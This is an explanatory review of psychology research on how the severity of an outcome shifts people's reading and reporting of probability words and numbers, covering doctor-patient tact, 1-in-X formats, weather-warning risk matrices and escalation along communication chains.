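Weber and Hilton originally suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe outcome draws attention to higher probabilities. Weber later proposed a possible mechanism, in which people start from what the phrase ordinarily means to them, imagine that the true figure is higher or lower, and adjust. Fear of being caught unprepared would make them think longer about the higher figures, so they would adjust upwards.

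On this description, people lean towards the less harmful mistake by imagining the disaster, so imagination is not a rival explanation. The two can be separated only when a person can picture a disaster vividly but can do nothing about it. Participants could picture the farmer's daughter eating a poisoned apple just as easily whether or not her father could build a fence, yet they gave higher estimates when he could. Harris adds that people usually feel more fear when they lack control, so if fear were driving the estimates, they should have been higher when he couldn't build the fence.

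Arousal is another possible explanation. A person with a stake in an outcome feels agitated when thinking about it, and may mistake the agitation for a sense that the outcome is likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, reported four studies supporting this, including one with soccer fans. People judged both desirable and undesirable events to be more likely than similar neutral ones. Arousal would also explain why Cohen and Wallsten found higher readings of probability words for more desirable outcomes, which can't be put down to tact because speakers don't need to soften good news.

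But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their combined analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Harris had also found no increase for very good outcomes in four earlier experiments with coloured grids. Arousal is therefore a poor explanation for now, and the higher readings for desirable outcomes remain unexplained unless Weber is right that missing a good opportunity is also a serious mistake. Harris disputes this, arguing that a person who misses a benefit has not suffered a loss.

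People's feelings may even lower their estimates. In an experiment by Pruitt and Hoge that Harris describes, participants estimated the chance that a particular light would flash, and a flash could win or lose them up to 50 cents. The more they stood to lose, the less likely they thought the flash was. That looks like wishful thinking, though Harris points out that participants may have reasonably doubted that an experimenter would take their money.

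### Is it an error?

Weber thinks the severity effect is a sensible response to the consequences of being wrong, not a mistake. Someone who hears "slight chance of skin cancer" rarely calculates anything and just has to decide how worried to be. A number that errs on the side of safety then takes the place of a full decision. Patients who used the most accurate number would go to fewer check-ups, and some would die as a result. In a later study of how people value gambles, *Reasons for Rank-Dependent Utility Evaluation*, Weber and Kirsner (1997) considered three reasons why the weight people give to a result might depend on how good or bad it is: a flaw in perception, a stable personality trait, or a rational response to unequal losses. They regard only the flaw in perception as indefensible.

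Reading severity into a probability word causes trouble when someone else, or the same person at a later step in the decision, accounts for severity again. Suppose a town can spend $2 million on a barrier that would prevent $10 million of flood damage. An engineer calls the flood "unlikely", and the council takes this to mean anything from 0 to 33%, with every value equally likely. The average is 16.5%, so the expected damage is $1.65 million, less than the barrier costs. If the flood comes and the town has no barrier, it is $8 million worse off than if it had built one. If the town builds the barrier and the flood doesn't come, it has wasted $2 million. A council member who responds to this four-to-one imbalance by reading "unlikely" as 26.4% will calculate an expected damage of $2.64 million and vote to build. That council member has counted the $10 million twice, once in the probability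 and once in the damage.

The town may still have good reasons to build, such as a wish to avoid any chance of ruin. But a council that wants a margin of safety can add it openly, for example by agreeing to build whenever the expected damage exceeds $1.5 million. Everyone can then see the margin and argue about it. If the council raises the probability instead, the next person who uses the number can't see the margin and may add another.

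People might avoid this if they knew they were skewing their estimates and could subtract the margin before calculating. Harris thinks they mostly don't know. He cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated each other's price limits and erred in their own favour. Some kept believing their estimates after the other side revealed the real limit, and concluded that their opponents were lying.

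In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), legal scholar Cass Sunstein and economist Richard Zeckhauser describe a more extreme reaction. They argue that people facing a fearsome risk often neglect its probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions, with harmful results. Their argument concerns how much weight people give a probability more than how they read the words.

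If face management explains the effect, whether a listener has misunderstood depends on what the speaker meant. A patient who takes a doctor's "possibly" as tact, and reads it as 74%, may have understood correctly. But if the doctor was unsure, and meant the 55% that people attach to a doubtful "possibly", the patient's estimate is 19 points too high.

Whether the severity effect is an error depends on what people want the number for. Someone deciding how careful to be has good reason to raise the probability when the outcome is severe. But people who want to know what an expert believes, or who need a probability to multiply by a loss, should raise it only by as much as the expert is likely to have understated it. Most of the experiments on probability words asked participants what the speaker meant, so those who raised their answers to guard against their own losses got the question wrong,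 though the same habit may be prudent in a clinic.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes who is speaking, what the recipient can do, or which mistake is worse:

| Change to the experiment | Face management | Leaning towards the cheaper mistake | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impersonal report replaces the doctor | effect disappears | effect remains | effect remains |
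| Nobody can act on the information | effect remains | effect disappears | effect remains |
| Overreacting becomes the costlier mistake | effect remains | effect reverses | effect remains |
| The outcome is very good instead of very bad | effect disappears | Weber: effect remains; Harris: effect disappears | effect remains |

The effect appeared in the island experiment, where nobody's feelings were at stake, which counts against face management as a complete explanation. Leaning doesn't seem to be a complete explanation either, because the effect also appeared in the deafness experiment, where there was no decision to make. Both probably contribute, with tact mattering more in a consulting room and the consequences of mistakes mattering more in a public warning.

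An experiment that made overreaction the more harmful mistake would be especially informative, because only one of the explanations predicts that the effect would reverse. Some participants could be told that the disease is easy to treat once symptoms appear, but that the preventive drug often damages the liver. If people lean towards the less harmful mistake, these participants should read "possibly" as a lower probability than participants who can take a harmless drug. Participants who think the doctor is softening bad news should read it as equally high in both cases.

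The effect of severity should also shrink as the speaker's language becomes more precise, because people can shift their interpretation only within the range of meanings the words allow. A precise number that they trust should eliminate the effect. Tact is harder to remove with precise language, because a kind doctor who believes that the chance is 70% can say "50%" as easily as "possibly".

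## Does stating a number remove the effect?

Severity can change what readers take a vague word such as "unlikely" to mean, and replacing the word with a number such as 10% should prevent this.

Stating a number removes only part of the effect. Readers generally seem to know what number they were given. But their own estimate of the risk can still rise when the outcome is worse, and if the outcome is frightening, they may hardly use the number when they decide what to do.

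### When there is a number to copy

The closest thing to a direct test is part of Fischer and Jungermann's study of headaches and blindness, which Harris describes. Participants read that drugs for a certain disease usually cause a side effect in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and that the leaflet for one of these drugs said it "rarely" did. They then chose the numerical interval that best matched "rarely". Severity made no difference to their choices. Harris finds this unsurprising because the question gave participants a number to anchor on.

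Harris treats the anchor as a flaw in the experiment, since it could hide a real effect of severity on how people interpret the word. But a writer who wants to be understood gives a number to anchor readers' interpretation. This is one experiment, though, and its number described similar drugs, not the drug in the leaflet.

A statement about how many people an outcome affects may work partly like a number. Clelland's doctoral thesis, *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information* (2022), tested "a few", "some", "many" and "most", as in "a few people suffer deafness". Participants judged deafness no more likely than insomnia, whichever of the four terms they read. Yet they more often suspected the doctor of being tactful when the side effect was deafness, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants did with "possibly".

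One possible reason is that "a few people" describes other patients, so even a tactful doctor seems to be reporting a fact about them rather than hedging about the listener's risk. Clelland is more cautious, noting that each of his participants saw only one of the two side effects, so the difference in severity may have been less noticeable to them than to Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants, who judged both.

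### The same number can feel different

Readers who can repeat a number correctly may still feel differently about it in different settings. In Windschitl and Weber's (1999) malaria experiment, reported in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, the same expert estimate of 30% seemed more threatening for Calcutta than for Honolulu. The researchers attributed such shifts partly to how well an event fits its setting. A tropical disease seems to belong in Calcutta, and this sense of fit affected people's certainty independently of how common they believed the disease to be.

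Participants in these experiments reported their certainty on scales without numbers. Windschitl (2003), in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood*, argues that such scales measure something different from what percentage scales measure. He says a person has both a belief about the objective probability of a hazard and a gut feeling about whether it will happen, and that the two can differ. For example, some people feel very uneasy on a plane while fully believing that flying is safer than driving.

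In one experiment, participants read that 12% of women had a disease. Some also read that 4% of men had it, and others that 20% of men did. Those who read the 4% figure saw women as more vulnerable than those who read the 20% figure did, although the figure for women was the same. In another study, such comparisons made participants feel that women were more likely to get one of two diseases, even though they believed that the other had the higher objective probability.

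People's gut feeling about a risk may affect what they do more than the probability they report. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, gave people statistics about a risk together with stories about single cases. The stories most strongly affected a non-numerical measure of perceived risk, which also best predicted what people intended to do. Answers on two probability scales mainly followed the statistics. Checking only whether readers could report the right percentage would have missed most of the stories' influence.

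These experiments show that context can change how a stated number feels, so severity might too, but none of them compared a mild outcome with a severe one.

### Ebola and Lyme disease at the same odds

Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, varied both the severity of the outcome and the format of the number in two preregistered experiments with 1,318 participants. People tend to judge a risk as higher when it is written in the 1-in-X format, such as "1 in 12", than when the same risk is written as "3 in 36". Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *1-in-X bias*, found this in experiments with 975 adults and suggested that the format might cause the same overestimation as a severe outcome. If so, the two effects should amplify each other, and a "1 in 7" chance of something terrible would be especially misleading.

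In the first experiment, 697 people imagined a trip to Sierra Leone. In the scenario, a doctor told them their risk of catching either Lyme disease, described as not severe, or Ebola, described as killing half of those infected. The risk was about 1%, 8%, 14% or 33%. Each participant saw one of these risks, written either as a 1-in-X ratio (such as "1 in 7") or with larger numbers (such as "10 in 70"). They then answered the question "what is the probability that you will be infected" on a slider from 0 to 100%.

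The full results are in Clelland's thesis. On average, participants overestimated the risk by these amounts:

| Comparison | Average overestimate | Difference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola / Lyme disease | 18.9 / 13.7 points | 5.2 points | 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.09–0.39) |
| 1-in-X / larger numbers | 21.2 / 11.4 points | 9.7 points | 0.45 (0.3–0.6) |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. An effect of 0.24 is small. A randomly chosen person who read about Ebola would overestimate by more than a randomly chosen person who read about Lyme disease about 57 times out of 100. The figure was 56 for "possibly" deaf compared with "possibly" insomniac. By this measure, severity affected how people interpreted an exact ratio about as much as it had affected how they interpreted a vague word.

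The two biases did not amplify each other, as the 1-in-X format had nearly the same effect for Ebola (0.42) as for Lyme disease (0.49). Independent effects add up, so the averages imply an overestimate of roughly 24 points for Ebola in the 1-in-X format and 9 points for Lyme disease in the other format. A doctor who stops saying "1 in 7" should therefore reduce the overestimate by about ten points whatever the disease, but the five points due to severity will remain.

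These results look like strong evidence that numbers don't help. There are three reasons to read them more cautiously.

Clelland asked participants for their own opinion of the probability, not what they thought the doctor meant, and told them to answer intuitively without calculating. Clelland also excluded 142 of the original 905 volunteers because they admitted working out the exact answer, which removed people who had based their answers on the stated number.

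Ebola also fits the setting better than Lyme disease does. The description of Ebola mentioned its origin in sub-Saharan Africa, while the description of Lyme disease mentioned ticks and antibiotics but no place. Participants may have given Ebola a higher figure because it seemed more typical of Sierra Leone, much as malaria seemed more typical of Calcutta. This could account for some or all of the five points. An experiment could avoid the problem by telling some people that an invented disease is mild and others that it is deadly.

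The slider may also have measured worry. Windschitl cites research suggesting that some people use a probability scale to express how concerned they are, and that many choose 50% when they have no idea. Participants in the Ebola experiment faced risks that averaged 14%, but their answers averaged about 28% for Lyme disease and 33% for Ebola. The average was about double the risk even for Lyme disease, the milder of the two, so probably not every answer was a considered estimate.

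The results are also weak evidence that severity adds a fixed number of points to a probability rather than multiplying it, because the severity effect did not detectably change with the size of the stated risk. But fewer than 90 people, on average, judged each disease at each level of risk, and their answers varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a difference. A slider that runs from 0 to 100% also measures judgments of a 1% risk poorly, because a careless answer can be far too high but at most one point too low.

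### Seeing the probability, or suspecting the speaker

Showing people the probability did not remove the effect either. In the orchard experiments by Harris and colleagues, participants could see every good and bad tree while they answered, yet they gave higher estimates when the bad apples were poisonous rather than sour. When half the trees were bad, people who read about sour apples were fairly accurate, and those who read about poisonous apples overestimated. Looking more carefully would have brought their estimates closer to the true figure, so it can't fully explain the effect of severity.

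A grid of 2,236 cells is still different from a stated number. Participants didn't have time to count the cells, so they had to guess, and people who are guessing can lean towards the mistake with milder consequences. The experiments show that severity can affect people's estimates of a probability even when they have good evidence about it, but not what would have happened if the farmer had told participants that exactly 50% of his trees were bad.

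Listeners may also suspect that a speaker has softened a number out of tact, just as a speaker might soften a word. Sirota and Juanchich tested this in 2012, in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* According to Clelland, they found that expectations of politeness affected how people interpreted even an exact figure such as 50%, which changed their perception of the risk. People suspect tact more often when the news is worse, so severity can affect how they interpret numbers.

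### Reading the number correctly and ignoring it

Someone who reads a number correctly may still give it too little weight in a decision, and a clearer number won't change that.

Psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee produced the best-known example of this in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, give the median answers:

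| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A simple model shows how little the probability counted for the shock. Let v be what a person would pay to avoid the outcome if it were certain, and w(p) the weight that a probability p gets in the decision:

price = w(p) × v

Dividing the price at 1% by the price at 99% cancels v and leaves w(1%) / w(99%). If people weighted probabilities proportionally, this ratio would be 1/99, or about 0.01. It was 1/18, or about 0.06, for the cash and 7/10 for the shock. A 1% chance of the shock therefore carried 70% of the weight of a 99% chance, though presumably nobody thought that "1%" meant 70%.

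The prices also imply, oddly, that a precaution that cut the chance of a shock from 99% to 1% would be worth only $3, while one that removed the last 1% would be worth $7. For the cash, the same two reductions would be worth $17 and $1.

The table shows that this effect is distinct from the severity effect. At 99%, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid losing $20, so the shock was, if anything, the milder outcome. Its probability mattered less because the thought of it aroused more feeling. Severe outcomes usually arouse strong feelings too, but a large loss that arouses little feeling, such as a fall in a distant country's output, might not lead people to neglect probability in the same way.

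This is the probability neglect that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe. They point out that it can be especially harmful with dreadful events, because most of these are very improbable. Someone who ignores the difference between 1% and one in 100,000 may demand the same precautions against a risk a thousand times smaller, which is a bigger mistake than ignoring the difference between 50% and 60%.

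Later studies found similar patterns with other outcomes. Heard and Rakow report that people choosing between monetary losses looked up amounts and probabilities equally often, but people choosing between medical side effects looked up the outcomes more than the probabilities. In another study they cite, people deciding whether to eat beef considered probability when they read about "Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease", but relied on their emotional reactions when they read about "mad-cow disease".

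Heard and Rakow showed 85 students graphs with identical curves, one set relating smoking to lung cancer and the other relating driving speed to car crashes. Students rated the cancer risk higher overall, but their cancer ratings rose less between the lower and higher levels of risk than their crash ratings did. In a second experiment, with 100 participants, the differences between the two hazards were larger when people read a single written statement than when they saw a graph. A graph shows several levels of risk together, which may make it easier to see how much worse one is than another.

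This is weaker evidence of neglect than the electric shock result. The graphs showed relative risks, or multiples of a baseline risk, and three times the baseline risk of lung cancer may differ in probability from three times the baseline risk of a crash. Participants also rated how risky or safe each situation was and how important it was to keep the risk down, and it is reasonable to consider severity in all of these ratings. Since the ratings for cancer started higher, they also had less room to rise on the scale.

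### Do biased estimates change decisions?

Severity affected the yes-or-no choices of Clelland and Haigh's participants. This matters because a biased estimate is less important if people make the same choice anyway. After giving their estimates, 95.4% of those facing Ebola said they would accept a safe vaccine, compared with 90.6% of those facing Lyme disease. In the second experiment, 621 people considered a steroid for painful joints. When it carried a one-in-six risk of severe acne, 35.7% refused it, compared with 19.5% when the acne was mild.

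Neither result shows that anyone misunderstood a number, because severity is also a good reason to be careful.

Changing the number format is the cleaner test of whether a distorted estimate affects a decision, because "1 in 6" and "7 in 42" are the same probability and give no reason to choose differently. The format made no significant difference to decisions in either experiment. About 93% accepted the vaccine with either format. For mild acne, 23.4% refused the steroid when they read "1 in 6" and 15.5% when they read "7 in 42", a difference that could be due to chance. For severe acne, the refusal rates were nearly equal.

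With real money, the format did affect choices. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave people £1 and a choice between a certain small loss and a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, equal to the gamble's average loss, fewer people gambled if they read "1 in 20" than if they read "5 in 100". The format still affected choices when the certain loss was 6 pence, but not when it was 7 pence.

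These findings are consistent if a somewhat inflated estimate mainly changes decisions that are already close. Nearly everyone wanted the vaccine, so adding ten points to the perceived risk could change few decisions. But the steroid decision was less one-sided and the format still had no reliable effect, so how close a decision is can't be the full explanation. If severity inflates estimates of a stated number by about five points, as the Ebola experiment suggests, the effect probably matters most for people who are close to changing their minds.

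### Printing the number beside the word

Many institutions want to keep their verbal probability terms and add numbers to them. They usually publish a likelihood scale and expect readers to consult it, but readers seldom do. When David Budescu and colleagues gave people statements from the climate panel's reports with a link to its scale, participants opened the link about one time in eight. Other participants saw the numerical range in brackets after the term, and their interpretations agreed with the scale 40% of the time, compared with 27% for those given the link.

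*Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle and colleagues, describes that study and reports a larger comparison, in which 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant. Some saw only a phrase such as "very unlikely", and others saw "very unlikely (05–20%)". A third group could click to open a table, and a fourth could see the range by holding the mouse over the phrase.

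The researchers scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range was 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the score is 10/19, or about 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only the word and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets. The table and the mouse-over text did not substantially improve scores.

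Brackets clearly help people agree about what a word means, although even with the range in front of them, people matched it only about two-thirds of the way. Neither study tested whether brackets reduce the severity effect. A test would need to present the same word with and without its range, for a mild outcome and a severe one that are equally common. Brackets would reduce the effect if the gap between estimates for the two outcomes was smaller with the range than without it. Agreement might improve without any change in this gap if readers of both statements moved closer to the official range, but those who read about the severe outcome still gave higher estimates within it.

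The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) says there has been too little research on how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists. It calls for studies of whether different formats lead to different decisions, with the officials who manage risks taking part.

In theory, printing a numerical range in brackets should limit the effect without removing it. Suppose that, without the range, two readers think "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 40%, with every value equally likely. One thinks guessing too low is four times as bad as guessing too high, so the best reading for that person is 32%. The other thinks both mistakes are equally bad, so the best reading is 20%. If both accept a printed range of 5 to 20%, and again treat every value in it as equally likely, their readings become 17%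 and 12.5%, and the gap falls from 12 percentage points to 4.5.

A range that starts at zero, such as "less than 1%", gives less protection against the effect, because readers can still take it to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands. If an AI developer also stated a lower limit, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", readers who trusted the figures could differ by at most a factor of ten.

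## Do those who state the risk inflate it too?

A reader who interprets a warning exactly as its author intended can still overestimate the probability, because the author may have raised the stated likelihood to reflect the severity. Weather forecasters in Southeast Asia did this in two experiments, though not in every country. People giving a friend bad news tend to choose weaker words instead. Whether communicators inflate or understate a risk seems to depend on whom they are addressing and which mistake would be worse for them.

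### Forecasters with a risk matrix

Many weather agencies now warn people about the damage weather may do, as well as describing the weather. The World Meteorological Organization designed a risk matrix for these warnings. It has four rows for likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and four columns for the severity of impact, from "minimal" to "severe". The forecaster ticks one cell, and its colour, from green to red, sets the warning level.

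In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024), Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether the severity of an impact affects which row of the warning matrix people choose. Their 363 participants were forecasters, other weather scientists and trainees. Each scenario described an impact of heavy rain or river flooding and gave its likelihood as a numerical range, such as 20–40%. Participants clicked the cell for the warning they would issue. The layout of the matrix implies that a 20–40% chance belongs in the same row whether the impact is minor or severe.

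In a pilot study with 150 people, participants in the Philippines chose higher rows for more severe impacts, but those in Indonesia did not. In the main study, with 213 people in four countries, the Indonesians showed the effect and the Filipinos did not:

| Country | Effect in pilot (participants) | Effect in main study (participants) | Higher total for severe impacts | Endorsed the practice when asked |
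|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | no (113) | yes (84) | 61% | 19% |
| Malaysia | not included | no (23) | 52% | 17% |
| Philippines | yes (37) | no (32) | 47% | 19% |
| Vietnam | not included | yes (74) | 79% | 32% |

The fourth column gives the share of participants in the main study who gave their ten severe scenarios a higher total likelihood rating than their ten minor ones. The share is about 64% across the four countries. If severity had no effect, nearly half of participants would still fall in this group by chance, so the figures for Malaysia and the Philippines are not evidence of an effect.

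A recruitment mistake may better explain the missing effect in the Philippines than language does. The email inviting people to the main study included the research questions, so participants may have taken care to avoid showing the effect. In Malaysia, 23 people were probably too few to reveal a modest effect. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language explains both results, since the Malaysians and Filipinos answered in English, which was not their first language. But the Filipinos in the pilot also answered in English, and they showed the effect. We can therefore learn little about national habits from these results. Participants' level of experience with risk matrices made no difference.

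In both studies and in every country, participants also tended to choose a higher row when they chose a more severe column for the impact. This evidence is weaker because they chose the row and column with a single click. Someone who wanted a red or orange warning might have picked a higher row and a more severe column together to get it, although a further analysis by Liefgreen and colleagues suggests that this was not the main reason for the effect.

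### Severity already had its own column

In most earlier experiments, people could state only a likelihood, so they could convey that an outcome was serious only by raising its probability. The forecasters could convey seriousness through their choice of column, but many also chose a higher row for likelihood.

When a forecast fell between two terms, the forecasters may have chosen the one that seemed safer. In the UK Met Office's guidance, "very low" means 10–30% and "low" means 30–50%, so a forecast of 20–40% falls half in each. A forecaster could reasonably call that "low" for a severe impact and "very low" for a minor one. But a reader who looks up the two terms and takes the middle of each range will get 40% for the severe impact and 20% for the minor one. If only a quarter of forecasters made this distinction, the average for severe impacts would be five points higher than for minor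 ones.

The warning's colour depends on both the row and the column, so severity then affects it a second time. The same could happen with any risk matrix, including one for AI.

Readers could undo the inflation by adjusting downwards. Liefgreen and colleagues tested whether they do by showing the same participants warnings on the matrix and asking what percentage each one implied. Participants gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row. The Indonesians and Vietnamese did so for all four rows, the Malaysians for "medium" and "high", and the Filipinos for none. The people who most clearly inflated the likelihood as forecasters therefore inflated it again as readers. If forecasters add five percentage points and readers add another five, a severe event ends up ten points higher than a minor event with the same probability.

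Rarity complicates this result, as it did in the hurricane experiment. Severe floods are rare, so forecasters may use stronger terms for them simply to show that the chance is unusually high for such an event. Liefgreen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also cite unpublished work from their own group in which people still chose stronger words when only the event's consequences became more severe.

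In the reading task, the participants took "medium" to mean a higher percentage for a rare, severe impact than for a common, minor one. This is another reason to doubt that rarity is the whole explanation. If forecasters chose a row by comparing an event with its base rate, they should read other people's warnings the same way, and so take "medium" to mean a lower percentage for the rare, severe impact.

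### Forecasters who mostly reject the practice

Few participants approved of raising the likelihood when the researchers asked them about it directly. They saw a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood, then chose a warning for a severe impact with the same likelihood. One option changed only the severity column, while the other also moved up a likelihood row. In each country, between 17 and 32% chose the second option. Participants also rated how often they would move up a row in such cases, but these ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with what they had done in the main task.

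They may have been unaware of their habit. But the question covered only one scenario, and Liefgreen and colleagues say they did not design it as a thorough test of self-knowledge. Only 23 of 179 participants said they would never raise the row. A forecaster who raises the row in three cases out of ten could honestly choose the first option and still show the effect over 20 judgments.

Forecasts also change as an event approaches, which could make the problem worse. The effect was no larger when forecasters had already issued a warning for the same event two days earlier, although the researchers had expected it to be. In Indonesia and Vietnam, however, forecasters judging an impact of middling severity one day ahead chose a higher row if the previous forecast had been for a severe impact than if it had been for a minor one. This may be good judgment, because an earlier forecast of severe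 flooding can still contain useful information. Across all four countries, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Liefgreen and colleagues warn against treating any of this as evidence that forecasters are bad at their jobs. They think an ideal forecast would keep likelihood separate from severity, because its users have different needs. Suppose a hospital calls in extra staff once the chance of flooding reaches 10%, and a school closes once it reaches 30%. If the true chance is 20% and the forecaster inflates it to 35%, the hospital calls in extra staff either way, but the school closes when it would have preferred to stay open.

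Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, though, and a forecaster who is unsure of the probability has the same reason as a reader to overstate it, since that is the safer mistake. The less certain the forecaster is, the more it makes sense to overstate it.

This defence fits a forecaster's daily work better than it fits the experiment, where the scenarios supplied the probability and the matrix recorded severity separately. However, the experiment compared forecasters' answers about severe impacts only with their answers about minor ones, not with actual outcomes. Forecasters may have overstated the risk of severe impacts or understated the risk of minor ones, and correcting the wrong one would make warnings less accurate.

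### From one person to the next

A risk estimate often passes through several people before it reaches the public. For example, a scientist gives a percentage, a colleague summarises it in words, and a journalist asks someone what the words mean in numbers. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, reproduced this process in four studies with chains of five to seven stages. At each stage, participants took an answer from the previous stage and turned it from a number into words or from words into a number. One person might see 30% and choose "quite possible", and the next might see "quite possible" and write 40%.

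The estimates rose along the chain, which the researchers call the probability escalation effect. Even if each translation raised the figure by only a tenth, which participants probably wouldn't notice, 30% would become 48% after five translations.

Harris, Kau and Liefgreen expected severity to cause the increase, but estimates also rose for outcomes that were not severe and for good ones. They think the most likely explanation is that talking about an event draws attention to the possibility of it happening. Teigen notes that "it is possible" directs attention to the event happening, whereas "it is doubtful" directs it to the event not happening. If attention is the cause, a chain that relied on expressions like "doubtful" should show a smaller rise, or even a fall.

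People tend to read probability words as closer to 50% than the communicator intended, which would also raise their interpretations of small probabilities. But it would lower their interpretations of high ones, so it can't produce a rise at every level.

People also change the content of a message when they discuss a danger freely. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of up to ten people in Germany. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

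Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the curves the researchers fitted, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first, but 24% as many alarming ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would end about 69% alarming.

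It is less clear that people themselves became more worried along the chain. Moussaïd and colleagues describe how a conversation changes a person's view of the danger with the formula

new view = old view + s × (alarming share of the message − old view),

where views run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous) and s, the influence of the message, was about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 85% alarming should therefore move to 0.74. But the line that the researchers fitted to their data also subtracts 0.14, which the formula leaves out, and with that subtraction the same person ends at 0.60, slightly less worried than before. The discrepancy may have arisen because participants had not heard of triclosan. The first questionnaire therefore asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics, and only the second asked about triclosan itself.

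The scale also measured how dangerous people thought triclosan was, a judgment that mixes probability with severity. The experiment therefore supports the claim that messages become more alarming better than the claim that anyone's probability estimate rises.

Whether a message becomes more alarming or more reassuring may also depend on who is in the chain passing it on. Participants who saw triclosan as more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the relationship was weak. In computer simulations based on the experiment, chains of worried people made a neutral message more alarming, while chains of relaxed people made it more reassuring.

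In another chain experiment, reported by Newswise, messages became more negative as they passed along chains of eight people, more so for topics that people dread than for less frightening ones. The sixth person in some chains received the original balanced article as well as the latest message, but this did not reverse the shift. Keeping the original number in the message may help more than supplying the source again later. In research on messages from official documents, Salmen (2021) found that numbers conveyed uncertainty more accurately than words.

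### Choosing weaker words for bad news

Tact, by contrast, leads communicators to describe a risk in weaker terms. Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, asked 84 American adults to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's car would break down or shares would lose value. Participants chose from seven ranked expressions. When told to soften the news, they chose expressions that were on average 0.8 of a step weaker than when told to be informative. Trying to avoid blame lowered their choices by 0.4 of a step.

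Each of those participants followed all three instructions, so they may have exaggerated the differences between their answers. In a second experiment, 157 people each received only one instruction and had to convey a 60% chance. Those told to soften the news again chose weaker expressions, by 0.9 of a step. The difference was smaller for those told to avoid blame and could have been due to chance.

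In a third experiment, people described the chances of a burglary and of finding a good cheap car in their own city. Tactful speakers gave a lower probability for the burglary than plain speakers did, but a higher one for the car. Speakers who are being tactful seem to shift the probability towards what the listener would like to hear.

Softening doesn't always make a statement less accurate. In a later study, Sirota and Juanchich gave people the same 50% risks but no instructions about tact. Speakers who said they only wanted to inform chose words that they later translated as 57% on average. These speakers overstated the risk in 35% of their answers, far more often than they understated it. The average was about 50% for tactful speakers and about 46% for cautious ones. Tact may therefore have offset an existing tendency to overstate the risk. A few participants said they had exaggerated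 on purpose, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". However, the risks were a car breaking down and share prices falling, neither of which is a catastrophe.

People rely less on probability words when they write their own messages. *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad* describes a 2016 experiment by Thomas Holtgraves and Audrey Perdew in which participants had to say that a friend was possibly failing at university because of drinking too much. Participants were more indirect when addressing the friend than when telling someone else, and readers took the more indirect messages to express a lower probability. But participants seldom used words such as "probably", which the researchers had expected to matter.

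In the article's experiment, people did not reliably add hedges to soften a diagnosis. Uncertainty affected the number of hedges more, with letters averaging 5.6 when the diagnosis was uncertain and 3.0 when it was certain. Being tactful still took effort, since participants spent about nine minutes writing an uncertain diagnosis to the patient and seven writing one to the patient's doctor.

None of these experiments compared mild bad news with severe bad news, so they don't establish that people soften a message more as the outcome gets worse. They do suggest that softening is hard to correct for. A patient who hears "possibly" can ask what the doctor means by it, but when the doctor phrases the news indirectly, there is no single word to ask about.

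### When each tendency should win

Teigen describes the conflict as a paradox, because politeness calls for mild language while a serious public hazard may call for strong language. Tact should matter most when the listener's feelings are at stake, especially if they can do little about the news, and inflation when the speaker is warning many strangers who could still protect themselves. This fits the forecasters and the people talking to friends, but it is an inference from separate studies with different tasks. A better test would have the same doctors describe the same disease to a patient and in a public notice.

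How people state a probability also depends on what they want the audience to do. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, had 500 people tell 500 others the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, others if the guess was high, and others if it was low. Of those rewarded for accuracy, 14% preferred words to numbers, and an incentive to persuade raised that share by 25 percentage points. About three-quarters of those who wanted a high or low guess still stated a number within three points of the truth or erred in the direction that did not help them. Senders who preferred words slanted their messages more in words than in numbers, presumably because nobody can prove that "probable" is a lie when the chance is 57%.

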